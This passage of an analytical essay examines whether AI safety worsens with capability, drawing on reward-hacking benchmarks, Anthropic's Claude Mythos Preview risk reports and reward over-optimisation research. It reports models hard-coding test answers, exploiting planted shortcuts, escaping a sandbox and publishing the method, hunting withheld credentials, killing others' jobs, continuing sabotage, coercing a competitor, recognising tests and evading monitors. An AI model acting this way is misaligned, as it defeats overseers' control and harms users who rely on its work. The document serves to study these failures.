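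Real AI evaluators do give wrong scores. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, which score other models' answers, with between 0.6 billion and 20 billion parameters. Given a good answer and one that exploited a weakness in the scoring, they scored the good one higher between 68% and 84% of the time on average. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. These results add to Wang and Huang's doubts about evaluators that judge the whole job, because they show that the scores can be inaccurate, while Wang and Huang's concern is that such evaluators give only a single score.

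### The conjectured threshold

Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will begin to weaken an evaluation as well as work around it, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. They assume that evaluation coverage never improves as the agent becomes more capable, and that the agent can deliberately put effort into reducing that coverage.

Under these assumptions, they conjecture that an agent below some threshold of capability spends all its effort on the work, and greater capability would improve the developer's results. Above the threshold, the agent gains more by spending some effort on undermining the evaluation. They also conjecture that the developer's results could then get worse over a range of capability, which they call a capability trap.

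Wang and Huang's argument for a threshold is incomplete, because they have not shown in general that the advantage of undermining the evaluation keeps growing with capability. Their assumption about coverage also leaves out evaluators that improve along with the agent, which supporters of scalable oversight hope to build. They report no experiments on the conjectures or the proved results.

### Programs that pass the visible tests

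*SpecBench*, a study from the company Weco AI, provides some evidence for the optimistic side. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system kernel. For each task, the agents received a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features. In the database task, for instance, visible tests checked separately whether a program could join tables and group results, while hidden tests required both in one query.

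The study measures reward hacking as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The hidden tests added no requirements beyond the specification, so a program that fully met it would pass both the hidden and the visible tests. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, passed more of the hidden ones and so had smaller gaps between the two pass rates, though even the strongest had some gap.

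This is what the competence argument predicts. Deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A stronger model may have a smaller gap simply because it writes better software, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would knowingly take a shortcut.

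At least one agent exploited the visible tests. It had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run, but instead it stored the tests' expected outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

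Gaps also grew with task size. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

The number of visible tests hardly grew as the tasks got longer. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, and the long ones averaged 54 for 45,600. Tests per line therefore fell almost ninefold. This fits Wang and Huang's account of falling coverage, but the benchmark's designers chose the number of tests. The study can't show whether the gap would have grown as much if they had added tests in proportion to the code.

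### When more tests help

The researchers tried richer visible tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, rose by 25 points in the compiler task, and barely changed in several others. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks the right feedback, and can backfire when the work is too difficult.

Part of this evidence is thin, since the database task had only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points. A wider gap also doesn't always mean a worse program. A program that does nothing has no gap, and the gap can widen as a program improves. For example, if a program's visible score rises from 50% to 90% and its hidden score from 40% to 55%, the gap grows from 10 points to 35.

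The mixed results still conflict with the view that more coverage steadily reduces reward hacking. Wang and Huang advise developers to expand their checks as they add tools, and in their model, effort on one dimension has no effect on quality in another. In the compiler task, however, the added tests imposed conflicting requirements on closely connected code.

In another case, a large test suite omitted one kind of requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line compiler under human supervision, and the compiler passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. In SpecBench's tests, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The well-known suite contained only valid programs, so adding thousands more of the same kind would not have revealed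 the problem.

### Shortcuts planted in games

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to deliberate shortcut-taking in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They planted shortcuts in 21 text-based games, which the models played with access to simulated files. Depending on the game, a model could read a hidden solution, exploit a bug in the rules, read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. A program recorded each use of a shortcut.

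Each run contained three games. The hack rate is the share of runs in which a model used a planted shortcut at least once, averaged over the four kinds of shortcut. The win rate covers only games in which the model used no planted shortcut.

| Model | Hack rate | Win rate without hacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.0% | 48.4% |
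| gpt-oss-120B | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| o3 | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 22.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.3% | 52.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% | 50.7% |

Skill at the games barely predicts the hack rate. The correlation is about 0.33, and it falls to about 0.08 without Gemma, the weakest player. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won about equally often without hacks, but GLM-5.1 hacked nearly three times as often. The models also differed in which shortcuts they took. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of runs, so a low rate of one kind of shortcut did not reliably indicate a low rate of another. Some of these figures are based on only about 25 runs.

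In separate experiments with five models, hack rates generally rose as the games got harder, for example when a word-guessing game allowed two guesses instead of six. The rates fell when the researchers hid the solution more deeply among the files. Two models read the solution in every run when the instructions gave its location, but in none when they had to look for it.

Roth and colleagues fixed the number of planted shortcuts, so their results cannot show whether shortcuts multiply as systems gain tools or skill. The instructions for the main test did not forbid reading other files, so some models may have opened them while exploring. However, models still hacked, though less often, when explicitly told not to, and those that had hacked once in a series of games almost always did so again.

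*BAITBENCH* (2026) offers further evidence that models often recognise a shortcut. It planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and found 681 runs with reward hacking. In 404 of them (59%), the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. Another AI model made these classifications, so they may contain errors.

### Attempts, frequency and damage

Thaman's hardened sandbox prevented most exploits, while *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every leading coding model still attempted reward hacks in a hardened environment. Both findings can be true because a good barrier stops attempts from succeeding without removing models' tendency to make them. In both studies, attempts were rare on easy problems, and more models tended to make them on harder ones.

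A lower rate of reward hacking also doesn't necessarily mean less harm. An appendix to SpecBench describes an earlier experiment in which agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score measured each program alone, while the real test measured the speed of training a whole model with it. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the visible score without improving the real one in 84% of cases, compared with 71% for GPT-5.1-Codex. But the average difference between visible and real improvement was larger for GPT-5.1-Codex, at 0.96 times the original performance compared with 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5, though the margins of error for this difference were wide.

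*EvalSafetyGap*, the survey that does not infer a general effect of scale, warns against combining different mechanisms into one rate. It separates exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, tampering with the environment and neglecting unmeasured quality. SpecBench mostly found incomplete work, Roth and colleagues counted the use of planted shortcuts, and Wang and Huang's proof concerns neglect. The rate of one could therefore fall as capability increases while the rate of another rises.

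None of these studies counted how many harmful shortcuts became available as a system gained tools or skill. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model increasingly large sets of tools and measuring quality on the dimensions that nobody checks. Researchers could extend this test by searching for shortcuts at each step, then recording how often the model takes them and what damage follows.

The size of a gap is a poor predictor of the damage. The compiler that was really a table of answers had a gap of 97 points, but it would fail on the first new program anyone gave it, so its user would soon stop relying on it. The compiler that accepted faulty programs had a gap of only 14.5 points, but because it handled most valid programs correctly, its users might rely on it for much longer before discovering the fault.

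## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview, better aligned and judged riskier

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that of all the models it had released, its new one, Claude Mythos Preview, was the best aligned on essentially every measure the company had, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. These two claims, which seem to conflict, appear in the model's *System Card* (2026), a long report on its abilities and safety tests.

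Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's own staff used it widely.

### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountaineering guide. She takes more care than a novice, but clients hire her for harder climbs, and she can lead them to the most remote and dangerous parts of the mountain. Her clients may therefore face more danger than a novice's, even if she is the safer choice on any given route.

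Alignment here means how the model tends to behave in a given situation, while risk means the expected harm from everything it does. In the formula for uncaught harm, better alignment lowers the misbehaviour rate *q*, but uncaught harm can still rise if the other three terms grow enough.

Several of those other terms changed at once. Mythos Preview could do much harder research and engineering work than earlier models, so more of its tasks were hard. Staff also gave it more powerful permissions and checked on it less often, because it had proved so reliable. It therefore took more actions unsupervised, so people could miss more of its misbehaviour even if they reviewed as well as before. Capable models also tend to solve problems in ways that ordinary users find harder to follow, which makes casual checking less effective.

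The model could also take a wider range of actions. In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version to escape from a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox was supposed to reach only a few approved services, but the model found a way onto the open internet and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In other sessions, earlier versions searched a computer's running processes for login credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. Like the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face, these models could do more than their developer had permitted.

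A simple error can also do more damage when the model has more power. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation job that no longer produced useful results. The model shut down every similar job, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful.

The guide comparison explains the risk from harder work better than the risk from escapes. A developer can give a strong model easy tasks, just as a client can hire an experienced guide for an easy climb, but the model still has the skill to get around a barrier.

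Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model, which lacked some of the company's most effective training changes. The company attributes the increase in incidents mainly to wider use, and to a lesser extent to slightly worse behaviour in those earlier versions. Separating the two causes requires knowing the number of tasks as well as the number of incidents.

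### What the tests measured

The company's broadest test was an automated audit. An AI investigator set up situations that might lead the tested model to misbehave, and an AI judge scored the result. Two investigators each worked through about 1,150 scenarios per tested model, for a total of about 2,300 investigations of each model.

Anthropic reports these improvements over Claude Opus 4.6, the model's predecessor, or over earlier Claude models in general:

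- In adversarial tests, attempts to misuse the model succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6.
- Behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half.
- In simulated emergencies on live computer systems, the model took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, a significant improvement on all previous models.
- On impossible coding tasks, it cheated slightly less often than any earlier model. On impossible tasks in ordinary desktop programs, it cheated substantially less often.

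Anthropic trained the model and designed most of these tests. It also used Petri, an open-source version of its audit, to compare an earlier version of Mythos Preview with other developers' models. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored the results, which reduces the worry that Claude scored itself too generously. Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on the safety measures.

Mythos Preview did worse than other models on a few tests. External testers started models partway through an AI safety project, with a transcript that showed the models already undermining the research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its output failed to match its written reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet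 4.6.

These results show that a model can behave better on average and worse in one particular situation. The percentages aren't forecasts of sabotage in real work, because a model would have to start undermining the research before it could continue, and Mythos Preview never started to in the testers' unprompted scenarios.

Andon Labs, an outside testing company, found another exception. It had an earlier version of Mythos Preview run a simulated vending machine business against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, with instructions that only the most profitable agents would survive. Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then threatened to cut off supplies unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the other models behaved so aggressively.

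### The argument from earlier models

The tests could have missed a serious problem, so Anthropic also relied on its experience with earlier models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which it published on the same day as the system card, contains what the company calls a continuity argument:

1. Earlier Claude models, up to and including Opus 4.6, were not good enough at deception to hide consistent harmful goals through a huge volume of use.
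2. People would therefore have seen warning signs if the models had such goals, and they saw none.
3. Anthropic's way of developing models therefore tends to produce models without such goals.
4. Mythos Preview came from a broadly similar process, so it probably lacks them too.

This is a carryover argument, and its last step depends on how much the new model resembles the old ones. Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before because capability jumped more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases. It still counted the argument as some evidence because it thought the aspects of development that matter most for alignment had changed less.

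The same concern limited the value of an earlier experiment. Anthropic had deliberately trained misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily make a model subtly or consistently misaligned. Mythos Preview is much more capable than Sonnet 4, so the company had little confidence that this finding would apply to the newer model.

The argument will also get weaker if models become better at hiding their goals. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before anyone has used a model, that it has harmful goals, and months of use then turn up no warning signs. If a model with harmful goals would have only a 1% chance of hiding them for that long, the clean record reduces the probability from 10% to about 0.1%. If it would have a 50% chance of hiding them, the same record reduces the probability only to about 5%.

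These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did measure a small increase in the ability to hide actions from a monitor. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a side task without the monitor noticing. When writing out long reasoning, earlier Claude models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. That rate is still low, and Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably carry out complex tasks in secret.

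### Very low, but higher than before

Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating covers harm that the model's own misaligned actions would substantially enable, such as planting flaws in software that a later misaligned model could exploit. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

In section 10.2 of the update, Anthropic says it would probably rate a much more capable model as riskier than Mythos Preview even if the two had the same observed tendencies. The company concludes that maintaining existing protections isn't enough as capability grows, and that progress on them has to accelerate. This comes close to explicitly rejecting a proportionality assumption.

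Suppose that with each new generation, wider use and greater power triple *n* × *L*, the number of consequential actions multiplied by the average loss from each missed case. Suppose better training and checking also halve *q* × *m*, the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share that overseers miss. Expected harm then rises by half with every generation and is about five times higher after four, even though alignment and oversight keep improving. To hold harm steady, the developer would have to cut *q* × *m* to a third of its previous value each time. In this example, the developer has to speed up only once but then keep to the faster pace, which will take more and more effort if further improvements become harder to find.

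Anthropic saw no fundamental barrier to keeping risk low at current and near-future capabilities, but said success was "far from guaranteed". Three days after publication, it clarified that this discussion concerned failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview, not every future alignment risk.

According to *Anthropic*, a HuffPost Greece news report, the company later postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 so it could first improve its alignment standards and the security of its models' weights. It also moved dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards. Dario Amodei described the delay as a precaution and said no safety incident had prompted it.

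### Whether the tests keep their meaning

Anyone who compares test results across model generations assumes that the tests measure the same thing each time. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, could make this false. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras will look more law-abiding as she gets better at spotting them, even if she drives just as fast everywhere else.

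Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of tasks in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8%. If its successor recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.2%. The tests would show a fourfold improvement even though behaviour in real use had not changed.

External testers, whose results appear in the Mythos Preview system card, measured how well three Claude models recognise tests. They took tasks from real use, reproduced them in two kinds of test setting, and asked each model to tell the real transcripts from the reproductions. They also counted how often the models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test.

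| | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, early version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first setting | 66% | 76% | 78% |
| Accuracy in the second setting | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Mentioned a test in ordinary scenarios | 16% | 0% | 12% |
| Mentioned a test in the sabotage scenarios | 3.9% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Both larger models recognised tests better than Sonnet 4.6 did, but Mythos Preview was not clearly better than Opus 4.6. The three models come from one developer and also differed in training, so comparing them can't establish how recognition changes with capability. Opus 4.6 could usually identify a test when asked but almost never mentioned one on its own, so a model's silence is poor evidence that it hasn't recognised a test.

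Anthropic therefore also examined Mythos Preview with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. In about 29% of the audit's conversations, the tool found signs that the model privately suspected it was being tested. In a sample of real coding sessions, it found such signs in seven of the model's roughly 2,700 turns. Anthropic had not used this method on earlier models, so the results don't show whether awareness of being tested had increased.

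Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. To check this, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse, but it stayed below the rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without suppression. Suppression had also led to modest increases in previous models, so the comparison probably isn't biased in Mythos Preview's favour. This is fairly good evidence that the measured improvement didn't come only from recognising tests.

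Anthropic had no direct proof that the method would expose a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test. The company relied more on monitoring real use, where there is no test to recognise. But real use is less varied than an audit and might never include the extreme situations in which a hidden problem would appear.

Tests can also become uninformative because the model's work changes. Before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, which missed the most concerning behaviour. That behaviour emerged in long sessions on networked computers, which the automated investigators found hard to imitate. Evaluation awareness isn't needed to explain the failure, since the tests covered too little of what the stronger model could now do.

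In a separate exercise, Anthropic's audit failed to detect a model that the company had deliberately trained to insert flaws into code. The model inserted flaws only after several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit never created those conditions.

More capable models can also improve the tests. Mythos Preview was a much more effective investigator than earlier models and produced more realistic scenarios. Anthropic ran the audit with both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 as investigators, and both produced the same overall comparison between the tested models.

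### Later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes two configurations of the next model in the series, which was more capable than any the company had trained before. Mythos 5 was slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment, although ahead of most earlier Claude models. This breaks the run of improvements that the trend argument relies on. The small difference is consistent with alignment scores fluctuating from one model to the next.

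Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but noted that the general release of Fable 5 had created new ways for harm to occur. It also reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words.

By September the rating had changed, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". The company said that recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain of its earlier assessment. In the automated audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Like Mythos Preview, it therefore had a better alignment score than its predecessor but a worse risk rating. In April, however, the company had attributed Mythos Preview's higher risk to greater capability and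 wider use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still gives experience with earlier models as one of its reasons for thinking severe hidden misalignment unlikely. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

The risk rating remained low in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September. It was still low for the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

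### Outside views of the ratings

All of these ratings are Anthropic's judgements of its own models. Mowshowitz writes that such assessments ultimately remain "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether the new model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. He objects more strongly to Anthropic's judgement of how much its models are speeding up its AI research.

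The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* counts the admission that the best-aligned model also carried the greatest risk among the most important sentences in the system card. The institute also worries that unauthorised users could gain access to Mythos and cause a loss of control, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic's rating for Mythos Preview excludes deliberate misuse, so it only partly addresses that concern.

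Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR has questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agrees that the risk is low. The post also covers a dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin objected that Anthropic had given up its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. He also criticised a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed hacking by Claude on misconfigured tests rather than misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that position. Amodei replied with a list of costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including delaying Mythos.

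## Fixed quantities in the opposite argument, that safety worsens with scale

Arguments that safety worsens as capability grows, such as one based on Anthropic rating its best-aligned model as its riskiest, can also treat changing quantities as fixed. Similarly, someone who predicts more fires in a growing town because it will have more houses has assumed that the fire brigade will stay the same size.

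### What pessimists hold fixed

Pessimistic arguments often hold one or more of these quantities fixed while capability grows:

- **The overseer.** In Leike's graph, the line for what people can evaluate stays level, since they work without AI help.
- **The proxy.** Pan and colleagues trained larger and larger agents on the same flawed rewards. A developer who saw cars stranded on a side road would probably rewrite the reward.
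- **The amount of training against the proxy.** A stronger model may exploit its score sooner, but developers can also stop training sooner.
- **The checking budget.** Wang and Huang's prediction that coverage will vanish requires spending on checks to grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools.
- **The permissions granted.** A forecast that a stronger agent will do more damage with a company's email account assumes that nobody will restrict its access.

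*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) explicitly assumes that the AI pursues a fixed objective, which scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable AI will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent that acted at random would struggle even to get a change accepted, so the grid would keep running, whereas a competent agent could do serious damage. They also show that limiting capability by the right amount can produce valuable results, and they accept that developers can typically correct an objective that causes trouble. Their result is therefore a warning about increasing capability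 while keeping the objective the same, and it is most worrying where the first failure would be irreversible.

### Training for a fixed length of time

In the 2023 forum dispute over whether capable systems are "easier to work with", one commenter objected that a technique can give worse results on a stronger model if developers reuse it unchanged. The commenter gave the example of "train for duration X", where a weaker model might still be improving when training ends, while a stronger one might already have learned to raise its score without doing better work.

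The same commenter conceded that performance would probably keep improving on most tasks if developers changed the stopping point as models became more capable. The objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that old techniques will work unchanged than against the claim that developers can adapt them.

The commenter thought such a case would be easy to construct from an earlier experiment on over-optimisation, which occurs when further gains on a proxy make the true result worse.

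### The over-optimisation experiment

That experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the language model.

Collecting enough human judgements to measure the true reward would have been expensive, so the team treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

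They optimised language models against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that its answers get higher proxy scores.

One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a rambling answer about a tornado highest. The top answer's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its true score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions were erratic, though averages over many questions were much smoother. Out of 30,000 answers to this question, the proxy scored a sensible one about a pothole highest.

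To measure the amount of optimisation, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting model:

KL = average of log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*))

Here *y* is an answer drawn from the optimised model, *π*(*y*) is the probability that this model gives it, and *π*₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives it. If the optimised model were ten times as likely as the starting model to give each of its answers, the divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000.

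The team defined *d* as the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gain in true reward, *R*, followed these formulas:

- Best-of-*n* sampling: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constant *α* describes how much optimisation helps at first, and *β* describes how quickly the benefit wears off. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

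- Best-of-*n* sampling peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), where *R* = *α*²/(4*β*).
- Reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = exp(*α*/*β* − 1), where *R* = *β* exp(*α*/*β* − 1).

The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held for *n* up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

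### Reward-model size and policy size

Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so developers could optimise further against them before the true reward began to fall. In reinforcement learning, the same *α* fitted reward models of every size. If *α* is 1 and a larger reward model reduces *β* from 0.5 to 0.4, the true reward peaks at *d* = 4.5 instead of *d* = 2.7, and the gain at the peak rises from 1.4 to 1.8. More preference data also helped, although in one test four passes over the same data did no better than one.

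The results on the size of the policy, the model being trained, do not support the forum objection. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and true scores, which indicates how far a policy is exploiting its proxy, was also almost the same. The larger policy moved less far from its starting point in the same number of reinforcement learning steps, so training both policies for a fixed number of steps would have been no more dangerous for the larger one.

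The experiment therefore shows that too much training against a fixed proxy does harm, but not that the harm begins sooner in stronger models. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

### Newer tests of model size

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger policies gain less from training with a fixed reward model. More recent experiments test whether larger policies also go wrong sooner.

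*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of "train for duration X". It trained models of three sizes for 600 steps on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers on separate benchmarks. The late scores below are averages over steps 400 to 600.

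| Policy size | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |

Every model fell from its peak, but the larger models still finished ahead, and the drop didn't grow steadily with model size. In these tests, reusing the same training length lost some of the possible improvement but didn't make the stronger model worse than the weaker one.

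Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also found that policy size had little effect, while the quality of the judge mattered far more. They measured how often a panel of three stronger models unanimously disagreed when the training judge newly counted a criterion as met. With a weak judge on medical questions, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three policy sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). With a much better judge, tested only on the smallest policy, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

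A study of creative writing gives the objection its best support. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of four sizes against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, and used a larger judge for the reference scores. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the roughly 460 steps. A training length chosen for the 4-billion-parameter policy would therefore have been more than twice the best length for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

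But the largest policy also had the highest peak, which is consistent with the commenter's concession. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, larger policies did better. Raychev and colleagues did only one training run for each combination, and their reference scores came from a language model, so the early peak may not be a general effect of size.

Models of similar size can also differ in whether they learn to exploit a proxy. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B was the only model with 7 or 8 billion parameters that did not learn to do this, even after training on examples. The study attributes susceptibility to a combination of capacity, design and pretraining data.

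### Optimisation relative to proxy quality

The formulas from Gao's team show why neither side can fix just one term. Let *d** be the value of *d* at which the true reward peaks, and let *x* = *d*/*d**. Substituting into the formulas gives the gain as a share of its maximum:

- Best-of-*n* sampling: *x*(2 − *x*)
- Reinforcement learning: *x*(1 − log *x*)

For a given method, this share depends only on *x*, the ratio of the optimisation applied (*d*) to the optimisation the proxy can withstand (*d**). The gain is at its maximum at *x* = 1. At *x* = 2, best-of-*n* sampling has lost all of the gain, and reinforcement learning keeps 61% of it. If a developer doubles *d* while a better reward model also doubles *d**, the ratio stays the same. A pessimist who increases *d* alone assumes that the proxy never improves, while an optimist who expects *x* to stay constant assumes that *d** grows in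 proportion to *d*.

Keeping pace may require much more than proportional effort. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse how the best achievable gain depends on *M*, the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, and *K*, the KL divergence that developers allow. In their mathematical model it grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

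so *K* should grow only as fast as log *M*. To double *K* safely, a developer would need roughly to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. Doubling both the data and *K* would eventually lead to over-optimisation. This counts against optimists who expect a proportional increase in feedback to be enough.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of *M* using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The square root of log *M* fitted the best gains well for proxies of three sizes, much better than *M* or √*M* did. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about equally well. The researchers had no human judgements and did not train the policies themselves, so exactly how fast data requirements grow is still uncertain.

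Developers can also improve the proxy in other ways, for example by using a larger judge. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, Raychev and colleagues got their best results from a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its verdict without reasoning first. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to its value in training. A version of a reasoning judge that scored 79.2% on such a test trained a better policy than a later version that scored 82.3%. The ratio *x* depends on how reliable a proxy remains under optimisation, which developers may discover only by optimising against it.

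### Changing the stopping point and the proxy

To stop training at the right time, developers need a sign that the true reward has peaked. The training score usually keeps rising after that peak, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible sign in the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less likely the same answers were without it. With weak judges, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

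This signal helps with a weak judge but not with an incomplete rubric. On medical questions with the better judge, stronger models preferred the trained policy's answers for 86% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original model's for 78% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A developer who stopped training when the rubric score peaked would still have ended up with a model that rated worse on overall quality.

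Developers can also change the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model *k* times. If each round covers a distance *d*/*k*, and *α* and *β* don't change, the total gain is

*k* × (*d*/*k*) × (*α* − *β* log(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d* + *β* log *k*)

The retraining adds *βd* log *k*, but this can't continue forever as the rounds get shorter. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the most robust approach was to pool all the preference data collected so far and restart the policy from its original state each round.

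*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. The paper's remedy is a reward model that keeps adapting to the policy's internal state. Yang and colleagues used a simpler remedy and ignored a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step. This raised the largest model's late science score from 50.4 to about 57. The score still fell well below its peak, so the change reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

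### What developers can decide

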